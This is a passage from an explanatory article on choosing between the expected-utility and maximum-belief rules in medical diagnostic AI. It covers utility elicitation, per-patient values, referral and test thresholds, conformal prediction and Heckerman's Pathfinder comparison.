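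If every entry could be built this way, 36 groups would need only 108 numbers, three for each group. In the lymph-node example, diagnosing cat-scratch disease as Hodgkin's disease would lose 5 points for the needless cancer treatment and 0.5 for the untreated infection. The total would be 5.5 instead of the 5 in the table, which would not change the recommendation.

Adding up the parts is safe only if how bad each harm is doesn't depend on the others. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013, a reissue of a 1998 paper) gives an example from prenatal testing in which the value of a future pregnancy depends on whether the woman has had a miscarriage. Most women who have had one want to be able to conceive again, but the same can't be assumed of women who haven't.

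*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a way to handle such cases without asking for the value of every combination of factors, of which there are 2ⁿ for n yes-or-no factors. The builder draws a diagram of which factors cause which, then asks for the value of each factor given the factors it directly affects. For example, the patient first values their own welfare, and then values a long or short hospital stay at each level of welfare.

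Some entries also incorporate probabilities. The treatment of Hodgkin's disease depends on how far it has spread, which the pathologist may not know at the time of diagnosis. Heckerman and the expert averaged over such unknowns, so a hospital that sees more advanced cases might need different utilities even if its patients had the same preferences.

### The expert's interests and the patient's

The expert's first answers differed from those a typical patient would give. He wanted to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment, because doing so helps research and may benefit future patients. Heckerman adds that experts suffer professional embarrassment over a wrong diagnosis and worry about legal liability. All three concerns make an error look worse than it is for the patient, and the first would assign a loss even to errors that don't harm the patient.

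Heckerman told the expert to ignore these concerns and imagine that he had the disease himself. This is sensible, but people can't always set aside a worry on request. The resulting utilities also belong to one pathologist and reflect his age, sex and state of health. Heckerman chose him because he knew the consequences of each mistake and the two already worked well together. He suggested that a clinician might know better what a typical patient wants. A builder could ask a clinician and several patients to fill in a sample of the same entries and look for large differences.

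A utility table can reflect an institution's interests more openly. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) illustrates its method with utilities for a medical facility. A correct all-clear has a utility of 1, because the patient pays the fee and needs no follow-up. A false positive has only a small negative value, since needless exploratory surgery rarely leads to a lawsuit, while a false negative can be quite costly. A system that correctly applied the expected-utility rule to this table would still recommend too much surgery for many patients, because the table leaves out their pain and risk.

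### A risk-value profile for each patient

In 2022, philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha proposed that clinical AI should take account of each patient's values. They object to programs that use one fixed threshold for everyone to turn a probability of cancer into a recommendation. Instead, a patient would fill in a questionnaire about missed cancers, false alarms and overtreatment, and the answers would form a risk-value profile.

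WashU, the university where Jha and Plutynski work, describes the two workflows that the team recommends for further study:

- The system calculates the probability of cancer from the scan alone. The doctor receives it along with the patient's profile and decides whether to call the patient back for a biopsy.
- The system combines the scan with the profile and recommends a biopsy or no further action. The doctor can accept or reject the recommendation.

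In the first workflow, the doctor supplies the values, much as Jeffrey wanted. In the second, the system applies the expected-utility rule with the patient's utilities. Both workflows keep a doctor involved in the decision, which most patients in the team's small survey wanted. Most also worried that a system might hide its uncertainty or ignore their values.

The profile has to yield a ratio of losses, which an ordinary questionnaire may not provide. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) gives a sample item that asks whether patients would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Agreement shows which error a patient fears more, but not by how much. The article also suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. That patient would have to consider a needless follow-up at least nine times as bad as a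 missed cancer, according to the formula for the decision threshold. Many people who dislike hospitals would probably reject that comparison. A standard gamble on each error would give a more usable answer.

### Objections to using each patient's values

A clinic can't spend 60 hours questioning every patient, but it could ask each one only about the few harms on which people differ, because most of Pathfinder's table describes medical consequences that are similar for everyone. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 comparisons per person to learn how people weigh the goals of a transplant system, even though they chose each comparison based on the earlier answers. Forty comparisons is still a lot for a frightened patient. Participants could also explain their choices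 in words, but language models given these explanations predicted the choices no better than a simple weighted sum did.

Preferences may also be unstable. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of Australian women, warns that attitudes can change after people receive information, and that stated preferences for hypothetical choices may not match real ones. It also mentions anchoring, in which a figure people have just seen influences their answers. A clinic can ask the important question twice, in different words. A difference between the answers matters only if it changes the recommendation, in which case the doctor should discuss the choice with the patient instead of averaging the answers.

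Fairness is harder to ensure, because two patients with identical scans could get different advice. That is right if they want different things, but not if one of them misunderstood the questionnaire or answered a poor translation of it. A team should therefore check whether the profiles of particular groups, such as patients with little schooling, change after a careful conversation. Patients who express no preference need default utilities, which will reflect someone else's values.

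The patient's choice can also leave others worse off. A patient who wants a biopsy at a 1% chance of cancer may take an appointment from someone with a 30% chance. Yamin and colleagues describe a low referral threshold as putting safety first and a high one as putting resources first. When resources are scarce, one patient's utilities aren't enough to decide who should get them.

Transplants are the clearest case, because a heart given to one patient is unavailable to the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore asked people what results they wanted from the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and greater equity, and combined the answers into one utility function. By that measure, the current US policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy designed to maximise the function achieved 95%. A diagnostic system could similarly weigh harms to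 the patient by the patient's own values and apply a publicly agreed penalty for using scarce appointments. Listing the penalty separately would let a doctor see when it had changed the advice.

### What recent studies of preferences can supply

Many researchers now measure preferences with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in several features. The choices show how much of one feature people will give up for another. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 such studies. The system's performance was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications, and the way it presented information was often the least important.

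Knowing that people value an extra percentage point of accuracy helps a company decide what to improve. But the builder can't fill in U(i,j) without also knowing whether people would rather avoid a missed cancer or a false alarm.

Two studies of cancer screening come closer because they treat the errors separately. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of the UK public to weigh cancers and deaths prevented against false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). They also looked for groups with different preferences. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* used similar features, which 100 members of the target population helped select. A builder could use such results as default utilities,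 with a separate table for each group if the groups differ greatly.

Language models already have defaults, although nobody may have chosen them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements of a patient's values. The models rated their own advice from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

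A small change isn't necessarily a mistake, because a patient's values may differ from the default without making another treatment better. Changes in the wrong direction are more worrying. Basu found that the share of ratings that moved in the expected direction ranged from 62.5% for Gemini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures come from only two cases and rely on the models' own ratings, so they are a reason to test a system before using it but can't be used to rank the models.

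Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make its advice more responsive to them. Asking it to score each treatment against those values raised the share of changes in its advice that went in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5% on one case, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A safer design is to have the model estimate only the probabilities and let a separate program apply the patient's losses.

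Researchers led by Isaac Kohane have proposed labels that would disclose the values built into clinical AI tools, such as a preference for saving money or for aggressive treatment. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* summarises the proposal. For a system that uses the expected-utility rule, the most informative label would be its table of losses.

### When the utilities are uncertain

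A builder rarely needs exact utilities. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes that good or even optimal decisions are possible without complete information about them. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) proposes ruling out options that can't be best given what is already known, and asking further questions only as needed.

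In the lymph-node example, "Hodgkin's" is the best recommendation when the patient has a 10% chance of the disease, and "cat-scratch" is the next best. The table below shows how far a single loss can move, with the others held fixed, before the recommendation changes.

| Harm | Assumed loss | "Hodgkin's" stays best if the loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Hodgkin's disease | 70 | Above 44.9 |
| Needless cancer treatment | 5 | Below 7.8 |
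| Untreated cat-scratch disease | 0.5 | Any amount |
| Needless antibiotics | 0.01 | Any amount |

The last two losses can't change the recommendation because "Hodgkin's" would be best even if both were zero. This example gives needless antibiotics a loss of 100 micromorts. Pathfinder's expert gave them a loss of 10 in the first version and 5 in the second, but all three figures lead to the same recommendation.

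The other two losses affect the choice almost entirely through their ratio, which is 14 here, well above the break-even ratio of about nine. If the chance of Hodgkin's disease is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from 8% to 12%, the break-even ratio ranges from 11.5 to 7.3, so a ratio of 14 still supports treatment.

Suppose the patient puts the loss from missing Hodgkin's disease between 60 and 75, and the loss from needless cancer treatment between 3 and 10. The first loss could be anywhere from 6 to 25 times the second, so these ranges don't settle the recommendation. The doctor should ask about the loss from needless treatment first, because its range includes its break-even point of 7.8, while the range for a missed case is entirely above its break-even point of 44.9.

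Two yes-or-no questions may be enough. The doctor first asks whether the patient would accept a 6.7% chance of immediate, painless death to avoid a needless course of cancer treatment. If not, "Hodgkin's" is best for every value between 60 and 75. If so, the doctor asks about an 8.3% chance. A patient who would accept that too should not have the cancer treatment, given only these three choices. Only a patient who would accept the 6.7% chance but not the 8.3% chance needs to say more exactly how bad a missed case would be.

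For a patient who declines the cancer treatment, the two smallest losses become important. Recommending "cat-scratch" is then better than recommending "viral" if leaving cat-scratch disease untreated is more than eight times as bad as taking needless antibiotics. With the assumed losses, the two recommendations differ by 0.042 points. This is small compared with 70, but it equals 420 micromorts, which Pathfinder's expert would have paid $4,200 to avoid at his earlier price.

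A builder can also calculate how much a patient's answer would reduce the expected loss. Suppose that the loss from needless cancer treatment is equally likely to be 3 or 10, and the other losses are as in the table. If the doctor doesn't ask the patient, the best choice is "Hodgkin's", with an average expected loss of 5.85. If the doctor asks first, the best choice is "Hodgkin's" for patients who answer 3 and "cat-scratch" for those who answer 10, and the average falls to 4.85. The question is worth about 1 point, less the trouble of asking. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) recommends using such calculations to concentrate on the questions that most affect the decision.

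Chajewska and colleagues tested a similar idea on real preferences. Their model of testing for Down's syndrome had 22 possible outcomes, so a full interview would have required a standard gamble for each. They had complete answers from 55 people and calculated which of 18 testing strategies was best for each person. Only four of the strategies were best for anyone. The team could therefore match people to a strategy with a short series of easier questions, such as which of two outcomes they preferred. This took at most six questions for a teenage mother and five for a 45-year-old. The questions differed because the chance of Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age, so different preferences determine the best strategy. With so few people in the data, a fifth strategy might be best for a new patient, and the questions would never lead to it.

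A hospital choosing a system for all its patients must judge it before knowing their values. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) discusses decision curve analysis, which compares systems at each decision threshold. If one system is best at every threshold patients are likely to have, the hospital can choose it without settling whose values are right. Averaging over the thresholds is riskier, because the method assumes a missed case is equally bad for everyone. A patient with losses of 70 and 10 has the same threshold, 12.5%, as one with losses of 35 and 5, but has twice as much to lose from a bad recommendation.

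## Fourth step: allow the system to test, refer or list several diseases

So far, every recommendation for the patient with the swollen lymph node has been the name of a disease. The best of them, "Hodgkin's", has an expected loss of 4.5 points, and neither rule can do better if the system may only name a disease. But a system can also recommend asking a specialist or ordering another test.

The expected-utility rule can recommend a test, a referral or a list of diseases without being changed. For each new action a, the builder adds a column to the table of losses, giving the action's loss for each disease the patient might have. The system then recommends the action with the lowest expected loss, Σᵢ p(i) L(i,a). The maximum-belief rule can't be extended in this way, because "ask a specialist" is not a hypothesis and has no degree of belief. A builder who wants a system using that rule to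 refer patients must add a confidence cut-off, and setting one requires judging how bad an error is compared with a referral.

### Referral to an expert

Suppose an expert reviewer always finds the right diagnosis, and the fee, delay and inconvenience of a review count as a loss of 1 point for the patient whatever the disease. The expected loss of a review is then 1, which is lower than 4.5 for "Hodgkin's" and about 7 for either infection.

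The value of perfect information is the most that anyone should give up to learn the truth. For this patient it is 4.5 points, because knowing the disease would lead to the correct diagnosis and no loss. No test or expert can be worth more than that. If the system would otherwise recommend "viral", a review seems to save 7.05 points, but recommending "Hodgkin's" would save 2.55 of those without a review.

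Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of Hodgkin's cases and wrongly diagnoses Hodgkin's in a share f of the other patients, the expected loss of a review is

1 + 0.10 × 70m + 0.90 × 5f = 1 + 7m + 4.5f

With both error rates at 10%, the loss is 2.15, and the review remains the best choice until both reach about 30%. A reviewer who never raises a false alarm is worth consulting only if they miss fewer than half the cases. These figures ignore confusion between the two infections, which adds very little to the loss.

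*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) applies a similar formula to 15 datasets, most of them from outside medicine. It assigns a loss of 10 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. Sending doubtful cases to a perfect reviewer lowered the average loss per case to 0.313, from 0.510 with a decision threshold alone. This benefit disappeared once reviewers erred in about 18% of cases. The main results table gives a much lower loss of 0.021, but that figure evidently leaves out the loss from reviews, which the method requested for 72% of cases.

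A reviewer's usual error rate may also be the wrong one to use for cases the system refers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when shown the wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of that lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to treat patients who needed treatment more often than clinicians with no AI did. That kind of error is the more harmful one in the lymph-node example, where each extra 10% of Hodgkin's cases missed adds 0.7 points to the loss from a review.

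The penalty assigned to a referral matters as much as the accuracy of the review. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) added a referral option to a system that recommends actions from chest X-rays. At the lowest penalty tested, the system referred every patient. No hospital could staff that many reviews, so the penalty has to include the use of scarce appointments.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for when a system should decline to answer comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose every error loses 1 and a referral costs c. Naming the top disease, which has probability p, has an expected loss of 1 − p. Naming it is therefore at least as good as referring the patient when 1 − p ≤ c, or

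p ≥ 1 − c

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should name the most probable disease when its probability is at least 80%, and refer otherwise. On a list of k diseases, the highest probability is always at least 1/k, so referring is never worthwhile if a referral is more than 1 − 1/k times as bad as an error. With two diseases, that limit is one half.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, once a probability is known to be above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

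The system also needs separate cut-offs when its probabilities are right but some errors are more harmful than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) explain in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that Chow considered only zero-one loss, and that later researchers extended the rule to any table of losses. The system refers the patient when even its best diagnosis has a higher expected loss than a referral.

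Suppose the lymph-node patient has either a viral infection or Hodgkin's disease, and a perfect review again loses 1 point. If Hodgkin's disease has probability h, naming "viral" loses 70h points on average and naming "Hodgkin's" loses 5(1 − h).

| Chance of Hodgkin's disease | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | Name "viral" |
| Between 1.4% and 80% | Ask for a review |
| Above 80% | Name "Hodgkin's" |

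The system needs to be 98.6% sure before it names the virus but only 80% sure before it names the cancer. With a single cut-off of 90%, it would send home a patient with a 5% chance of Hodgkin's disease, at an expected loss of 3.5 points, when a review would lose only 1. It would also review a patient with an 85% chance, losing 1 point, when naming the disease would have an expected loss of only 0.75.

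Low confidence alone is therefore a poor reason to refer. Suppose nine types of Hodgkin's disease with the same treatment each have probability 0.11, and a viral infection has probability 0.01. The system is only 11% confident in its top answer, but naming any of the nine types has an expected loss of just 0.05 points, so a review would waste nearly a whole point.

Reported confidence can also be high when the answer is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that interpret brain MRI scans, in which average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. A cut-off below that range would let many of the errors through. Letting the model decide when to abstain may not help either. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions, but the model abstained on only five of those 38.

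Some newer systems do better. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent that kept a wrong diagnosis at a confidence of 0.70 or more in only four of 546 hospital admissions. In one of the four, a case of pancreatitis, the agent had never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the test result, its confidence fell to 0.62, below the cut-off. The count of four measures how rare confident errors were but not how much harm each could do.

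### When a test is worth doing

Ordering a test and handing over the case are different actions with different losses, and a system that can only "abstain" can't distinguish them. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models 50 synthetic cases at four stages of completeness and let them give a diagnosis, ask for one more finding or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the complete cases. The models weren't given a table of losses, so the set-up didn't define how much another question was worth.

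With stated losses, the calculation is short. Suppose a test costs t points, detects a share s of the patients with the disease and gives a false alarm in a share f of those without it. Missing the disease loses B, and treating it needlessly loses H. Testing and then following the result has an expected loss of

t + p(1 − s)B + (1 − p)fH

The lower threshold is the value of p at which this loss equals pB, the loss from doing nothing, and the upper threshold is the value at which it equals (1 − p)H, the loss from treating everyone.

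- Test rather than do nothing if p is above (fH + t) / (fH + sB)
- Treat without testing if p is above ((1 − f)H − t) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − s)B)

Pauker and Kassirer introduced these two thresholds in 1980. For Hodgkin's disease, with losses of 70 and 5, a test might itself carry a loss of 0.5 points, detect 90% of cases and give a false alarm in 10% of other patients. That test is worth doing when the chance of disease is between 1.6% and 35%. At 10%, testing has an expected loss of 1.65, compared with 4.5 for treating at once. The range is wider for a more accurate test and narrower for one with a larger loss. If that loss is large enough, the two thresholds meet and the test is never worth doing.

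Outside the range, the result couldn't change the decision often enough to justify the test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise says that tests are useful only if the result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the method to patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. The World Health Organization advised testing all such patients and treating those who tested positive. The study first counted only deaths, not costs. For patients aged five and over ("adults" in the paper), it assumed that the drug kills one in 10,000 and that untreated malaria kills an extra 14 in 10,000. On these figures, treating without a test is worthwhile when the probability of malaria is above 1/14, or 7.1%.

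| Patient | Chance that malaria is the cause | Test is worthwhile between | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under five, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% and 3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Child under five, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% and 3.2% | Treat without testing |
| Adult, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% and 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
| Adult, rainy season | 25.1% | 3% and 60.9% | Test, and treat if positive |

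Only one of the four groups, adults in the rainy season, should have the test. The published thresholds imply that for these adults, a positive result raises the chance of malaria from 25% to about 45% and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. Treating them is worthwhile above 7.1%, so the result decides the treatment. For young children in the same season, malaria is so dangerous that treatment is worthwhile above 0.3%, and the chance stays higher than that even after a negative result.

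The advice in two of the rows depends on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, so slightly different estimates would reverse it. Such a reversal would matter little, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near a threshold. A larger concern is that the study counted deaths but not days of illness or lost work. Including those would favour treating more adults.

Including costs changes the advice for adults in the rainy season. The study valued an averted death at up to €3,150. At that value, the standard drug, at €2 a course, is worthwhile only above a 52.5% chance of malaria, and the test, at €0.71, costs slightly more than the €0.64 it could be worth, so an adult with a 25% chance should have neither. With an older drug combination at €0.14, and the same fevers and test, the treatment threshold falls to about 10%, and the best choice is to treat without testing. A system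 that followed the maximum-belief rule would give none of this advice, because it would name malaria only for young children in the rainy season.

The testing range also depends on the source of the treatment threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* reports calculated thresholds of 2–3% for treating tuberculosis of the lungs, compared with 20–50% when researchers derived them from clinicians' intuition. A system using one set of thresholds would test some patients whom a system using the other would treat or send home.

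### Ranked lists

Many systems print a ranked list instead of a single answer and leave the choice to the doctor. The builder still has to decide how to order the list and where to end it. In Heckerman and Horvitz's example, syphilis has a probability of only 0.01 and would come near the bottom of a list ordered by probability, even though penicillin has minimal side effects and untreated syphilis has severe consequences.

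The alternative is to rank diseases by the expected harm of missing them, which is the probability of each disease multiplied by the loss from overlooking it. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical patient with a rash.

| Disease | Probability | Loss if missed | Expected harm if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral rash | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
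| Drug reaction | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Syphilis | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 |

Syphilis is the least probable disease but has the highest expected harm. If the screen has room for three diseases, listing the three most probable includes the right one 99% of the time, but leaving out syphilis loses 0.20 points on average. Listing the three with the highest expected harm includes the right one only 76% of the time, but leaving out pityriasis rosea loses only 0.024 points on average. The second list is best for the patient, provided that the doctor acts on whatever is listed, although a builder who counts how often the true disease appears would choose the first.

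That proviso is a weakness of ordering by harm. A patient with a headache has a tiny chance of many deadly diseases, and a doctor who sees them at the top of every list will soon stop reading. Heckerman and Horvitz assume that considering an unnecessary treatment does little harm, while omitting one that the patient needs does a lot. This assumption is less reasonable when a doctor has to read the list than when a computer does the calculations. The system's builder can assign a small loss to each extra line and list a disease only if its expected harm exceeds that loss. With a loss of 0.05 points a line, the list for the rash would leave out only pityriasis rosea.

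A doctor who finds syphilis at the top may also take it for the likeliest diagnosis, so each line should show the probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long a list should be. It returns a set of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated. In a common version, the builder proceeds as follows:

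1. Collect cases with known diagnoses that the system has not seen, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, score the system's surprise at the truth as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct disease.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every disease whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.92, the system lists every disease with a probability of at least 0.08, so the lymph-node patient's list includes all three diseases. If the cut-off is 0.85, the system lists only diseases with a probability of at least 0.15, so the list contains only "viral".

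The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. The score for the new patient's true disease is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the true disease is on the list.

This is an average over all patients, so a system can achieve it even if its lists omit the correct disease for nearly everyone with a rare disease. In Singh and colleagues' tests, sets with a 90% target contained the correct answer for 30.5% of the rare-class cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised this to 92.2%, but the share of cases without a single clear answer rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. Separate cut-offs also require enough examples of each disease. With fewer than nine known cases of a disease, the only way to guarantee 90% is to list it for every patient.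 *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), on Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, takes this approach when a class has too few cases.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, so a list with one name may be right less often. If half the patients get a list of every disease, which is always correct, and the other half get a single name that is right 80% of the time, the overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different hospital. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which conformal guarantees weakened when the patient population changed.

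Most importantly for the choice of rule, coverage does not measure harm. The 10% of patients whose disease is missing from the list may be the ones with cancer. Even when the list contains the true disease, the doctor or system may choose an action that suits another disease on it.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show how to use the sets to choose an action. Earlier researchers had shown that calibrated probabilities suit a person who wants the best average result. Kiyani and colleagues prove that sets suit a person who wants a result guaranteed with, say, 90% probability. Such a person should compare each action's worst result across the diseases in the set and choose the action whose worst result is best.

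This kind of caution ignores losses from diseases outside the set, as the lymph-node example shows. "Viral" and "cat-scratch" together have a probability of 90%, so a set of those two is enough for 90% coverage. Within that set, choosing "cat-scratch" gives the smallest worst-case loss, 0.01 points. The loss is therefore at most 0.01 with 90% probability, but the expected loss is 7.008 because the other 10% of patients lose 70 points each. At 95% coverage, the set has to include Hodgkin's disease and the best action becomes the expert review, so choosing the coverage rate amounts to making a value judgement.

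Newer methods include harm directly in the calculation. The Parkinson's study assigns a penalty to each kind of misdiagnosis, as well as a penalty of 0.5 for listing two diagnoses and 1 for listing three. Its penalty-based step can only add diagnoses to a set that already meets the coverage target, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Li and Yu penalise harmful actions when a severe disease is likely, then check the results on separate cases. For chest X-rays, the harmful action was to do nothing about an abnormal scan. The share of abnormal scans with this error fell from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average loss, calculated from a table that clinicians had helped to write, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. If that table is right, the extra caution made patients worse off on average. A separate limit on severe errors makes sense only if the table's losses for them are too low or if a hospital wants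 to cap such errors whatever the average loss. In the first case, the builder could correct the table instead.

Proving that a system stays under such a ceiling takes more cases than many hospitals have. Li and Yu's skin-cancer system made no severe errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but they did not certify an error rate below 5%. A system with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors on 42 cases about 12% of the time, and the team had to apply a stricter standard because it was testing many versions at once. To certify a rate below 1% on the chest X-rays, the team would have needed at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, but it had 366.

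Producing a shorter list of diseases can mean more invasive tests for the patient. *COINS* (2026) applies conformal prediction in stages, starting with a clinical examination and going on to a biopsy if the diagnosis is still unclear. The version tuned to produce the smallest final lists relied on more biopsies than the version tuned to settle cases early and at low cost, and it scored worse once the cost of biopsies was counted.

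## What happened when the rules were compared in diagnostic systems

If a system's probabilities and utilities are right, the expected-utility rule gives the best recommendations on average. Real systems have errors in both, so a builder needs tests to learn how much the choice of rule matters. A fair test applies both rules to the same probabilities and scores the results with the same utilities. Several of the tests below also changed the probabilities, so part of the gain in those tests came from that change instead of the rule.

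These studies evaluated recommendations against an expert's opinion, a known diagnosis or a table of utilities. None followed patients to see whether their health improved.

### Pathfinder in 1988

The first comparison grew out of a change to Pathfinder. Without telling their expert, the developers replaced the program's original method of combining evidence, naive Dempster–Shafer, with Bayes' theorem. Heckerman recounts that the expert ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Other researchers were arguing at workshops that the choice of method hardly affected how well large systems performed, and Heckerman designed an experiment to test that claim. A small part of the experiment compared the two rules for choosing a diagnosis.

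Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that community pathologists had referred to the expert. A trainee pathologist examined each biopsy and entered every notable feature. The expert did not look through the microscope, because he would have seen more than was entered into the programs. Three methods then used the same findings and expert probabilities to calculate a degree of belief for each of 51 diseases. They were simple Bayes, which applies Bayes' theorem and treats the findings as independent given each disease; odds-likelihood updating, which adjusts the belief in each disease separately by its likelihood ratios; and the naive Dempster–Shafer method.

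The expert read the same list of findings and wrote down his own probabilities, which he could revise after seeing the output of the three methods. The standard diagnosis was the one with the highest expected utility according to his revised probabilities and his utilities. Heckerman used the same probabilities and utilities to score each method's diagnosis, so a method lost no expected utility when its diagnosis matched the standard.

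The comparison excluded two cases. The expert found their lists of findings confusing, and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a belief of zero, so neither the most-believed rule nor the expected-utility rule had a basis for choosing a diagnosis. Simple Bayes can give this result only if, for each disease, at least one of the findings has a probability of zero given that disease.

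Heckerman applied the maximum-belief rule to all three methods, but the expected-utility rule only to simple Bayes, whose output obeys the laws of probability.

| Method | Rule | Matches with the standard, out of 24 | Average loss compared with the standard, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | Expected utility | 17 | 811 |
| Simple Bayes | Maximum belief | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | Maximum belief | 17 | 831 |
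| Naive Dempster–Shafer | Maximum belief | 12 | 10,587 |

Switching to the expected-utility rule saved 20 micromorts per patient, worth $200 at the expert's price of $10 per micromort, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing the naive Dempster–Shafer method with simple Bayes saved nearly 500 times as much, about 9,800 micromorts, or roughly a one-in-100 chance of death. That difference was significant at the 0.004 level.

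A perfect choice of diagnosis for every patient would have saved all 831 micromorts. The expected-utility rule saved about 2% of this. Heckerman treats the other 811 as the most that improving the program's medical knowledge could save, for example through more careful probabilities.

The expert also rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10. Simple Bayes averaged 8.5, odds-likelihood updating 7.3 and the naive Dempster–Shafer method 0.03. The first two had the same loss despite their different ratings. Under the maximum-belief rule, better probabilities help a patient only if they change which disease is believed most.

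### Why the rules came out so close

Heckerman attributes the small gap to the nature of the cases. The trainee had entered all the notable features, which usually leaves little doubt about the diagnosis. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. The utilities also seldom made an improbable disease the best diagnosis. In the lymph-node example, even Hodgkin's disease needs a probability of 6.7% before treatment is worthwhile, so the remaining 5% would not have been enough to justify treating it.

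The two rules therefore had a real chance to differ in only about four cases. They must have differed in at least one, because their average losses were not equal. In ordinary use, a pathologist first enters a few features, and Pathfinder suggests what to look for next. The rules would probably disagree more often at that stage, when several diseases are still plausible.

Some of the agreement between the rules may also have come from faulty probabilities. Simple Bayes counted related findings as separate evidence, and Heckerman found that this sometimes made its probabilities too extreme. This error lowers the probabilities of the less likely diseases, so the expected-utility rule selects the most believed disease more often.

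The sample was too small to rule out an important difference. For the patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, the expected-utility rule saves 2.55 points, or 25,500 micromorts. If one patient in 20 were like this, the average saving would be 1,275 micromorts per patient, more than 60 times what Heckerman measured. But a random sample of 24 patients would have a 29% chance of including no such patient. Heckerman also weighted each case by how common its diagnosis was, so a few common diseases could largely determine the average.

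The results depend heavily on one expert, who supplied the program's probabilities, the utilities and the standard. When Heckerman scored the expert's first set of probabilities against the revised set, the first set lost 84 micromorts per patient. Revising the probabilities therefore made four times as much difference as changing the rule. A patient with different utilities might also have had a different threshold for treatment, and the two rules might then have disagreed in more cases.

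The scoring probably favoured the expected-utility rule, because the standard used the same rule and utilities. Counting how often each rule named the patient's actual disease might have reversed their ranking. Heckerman used the actual diagnosis only to weight the cases.

Heckerman warns against applying the result to other fields without separate evidence. The formulas predict this result when the findings make the diagnosis nearly certain, and it gives little guidance for a clinic where diagnoses are less certain.

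### A later Pathfinder with better probabilities

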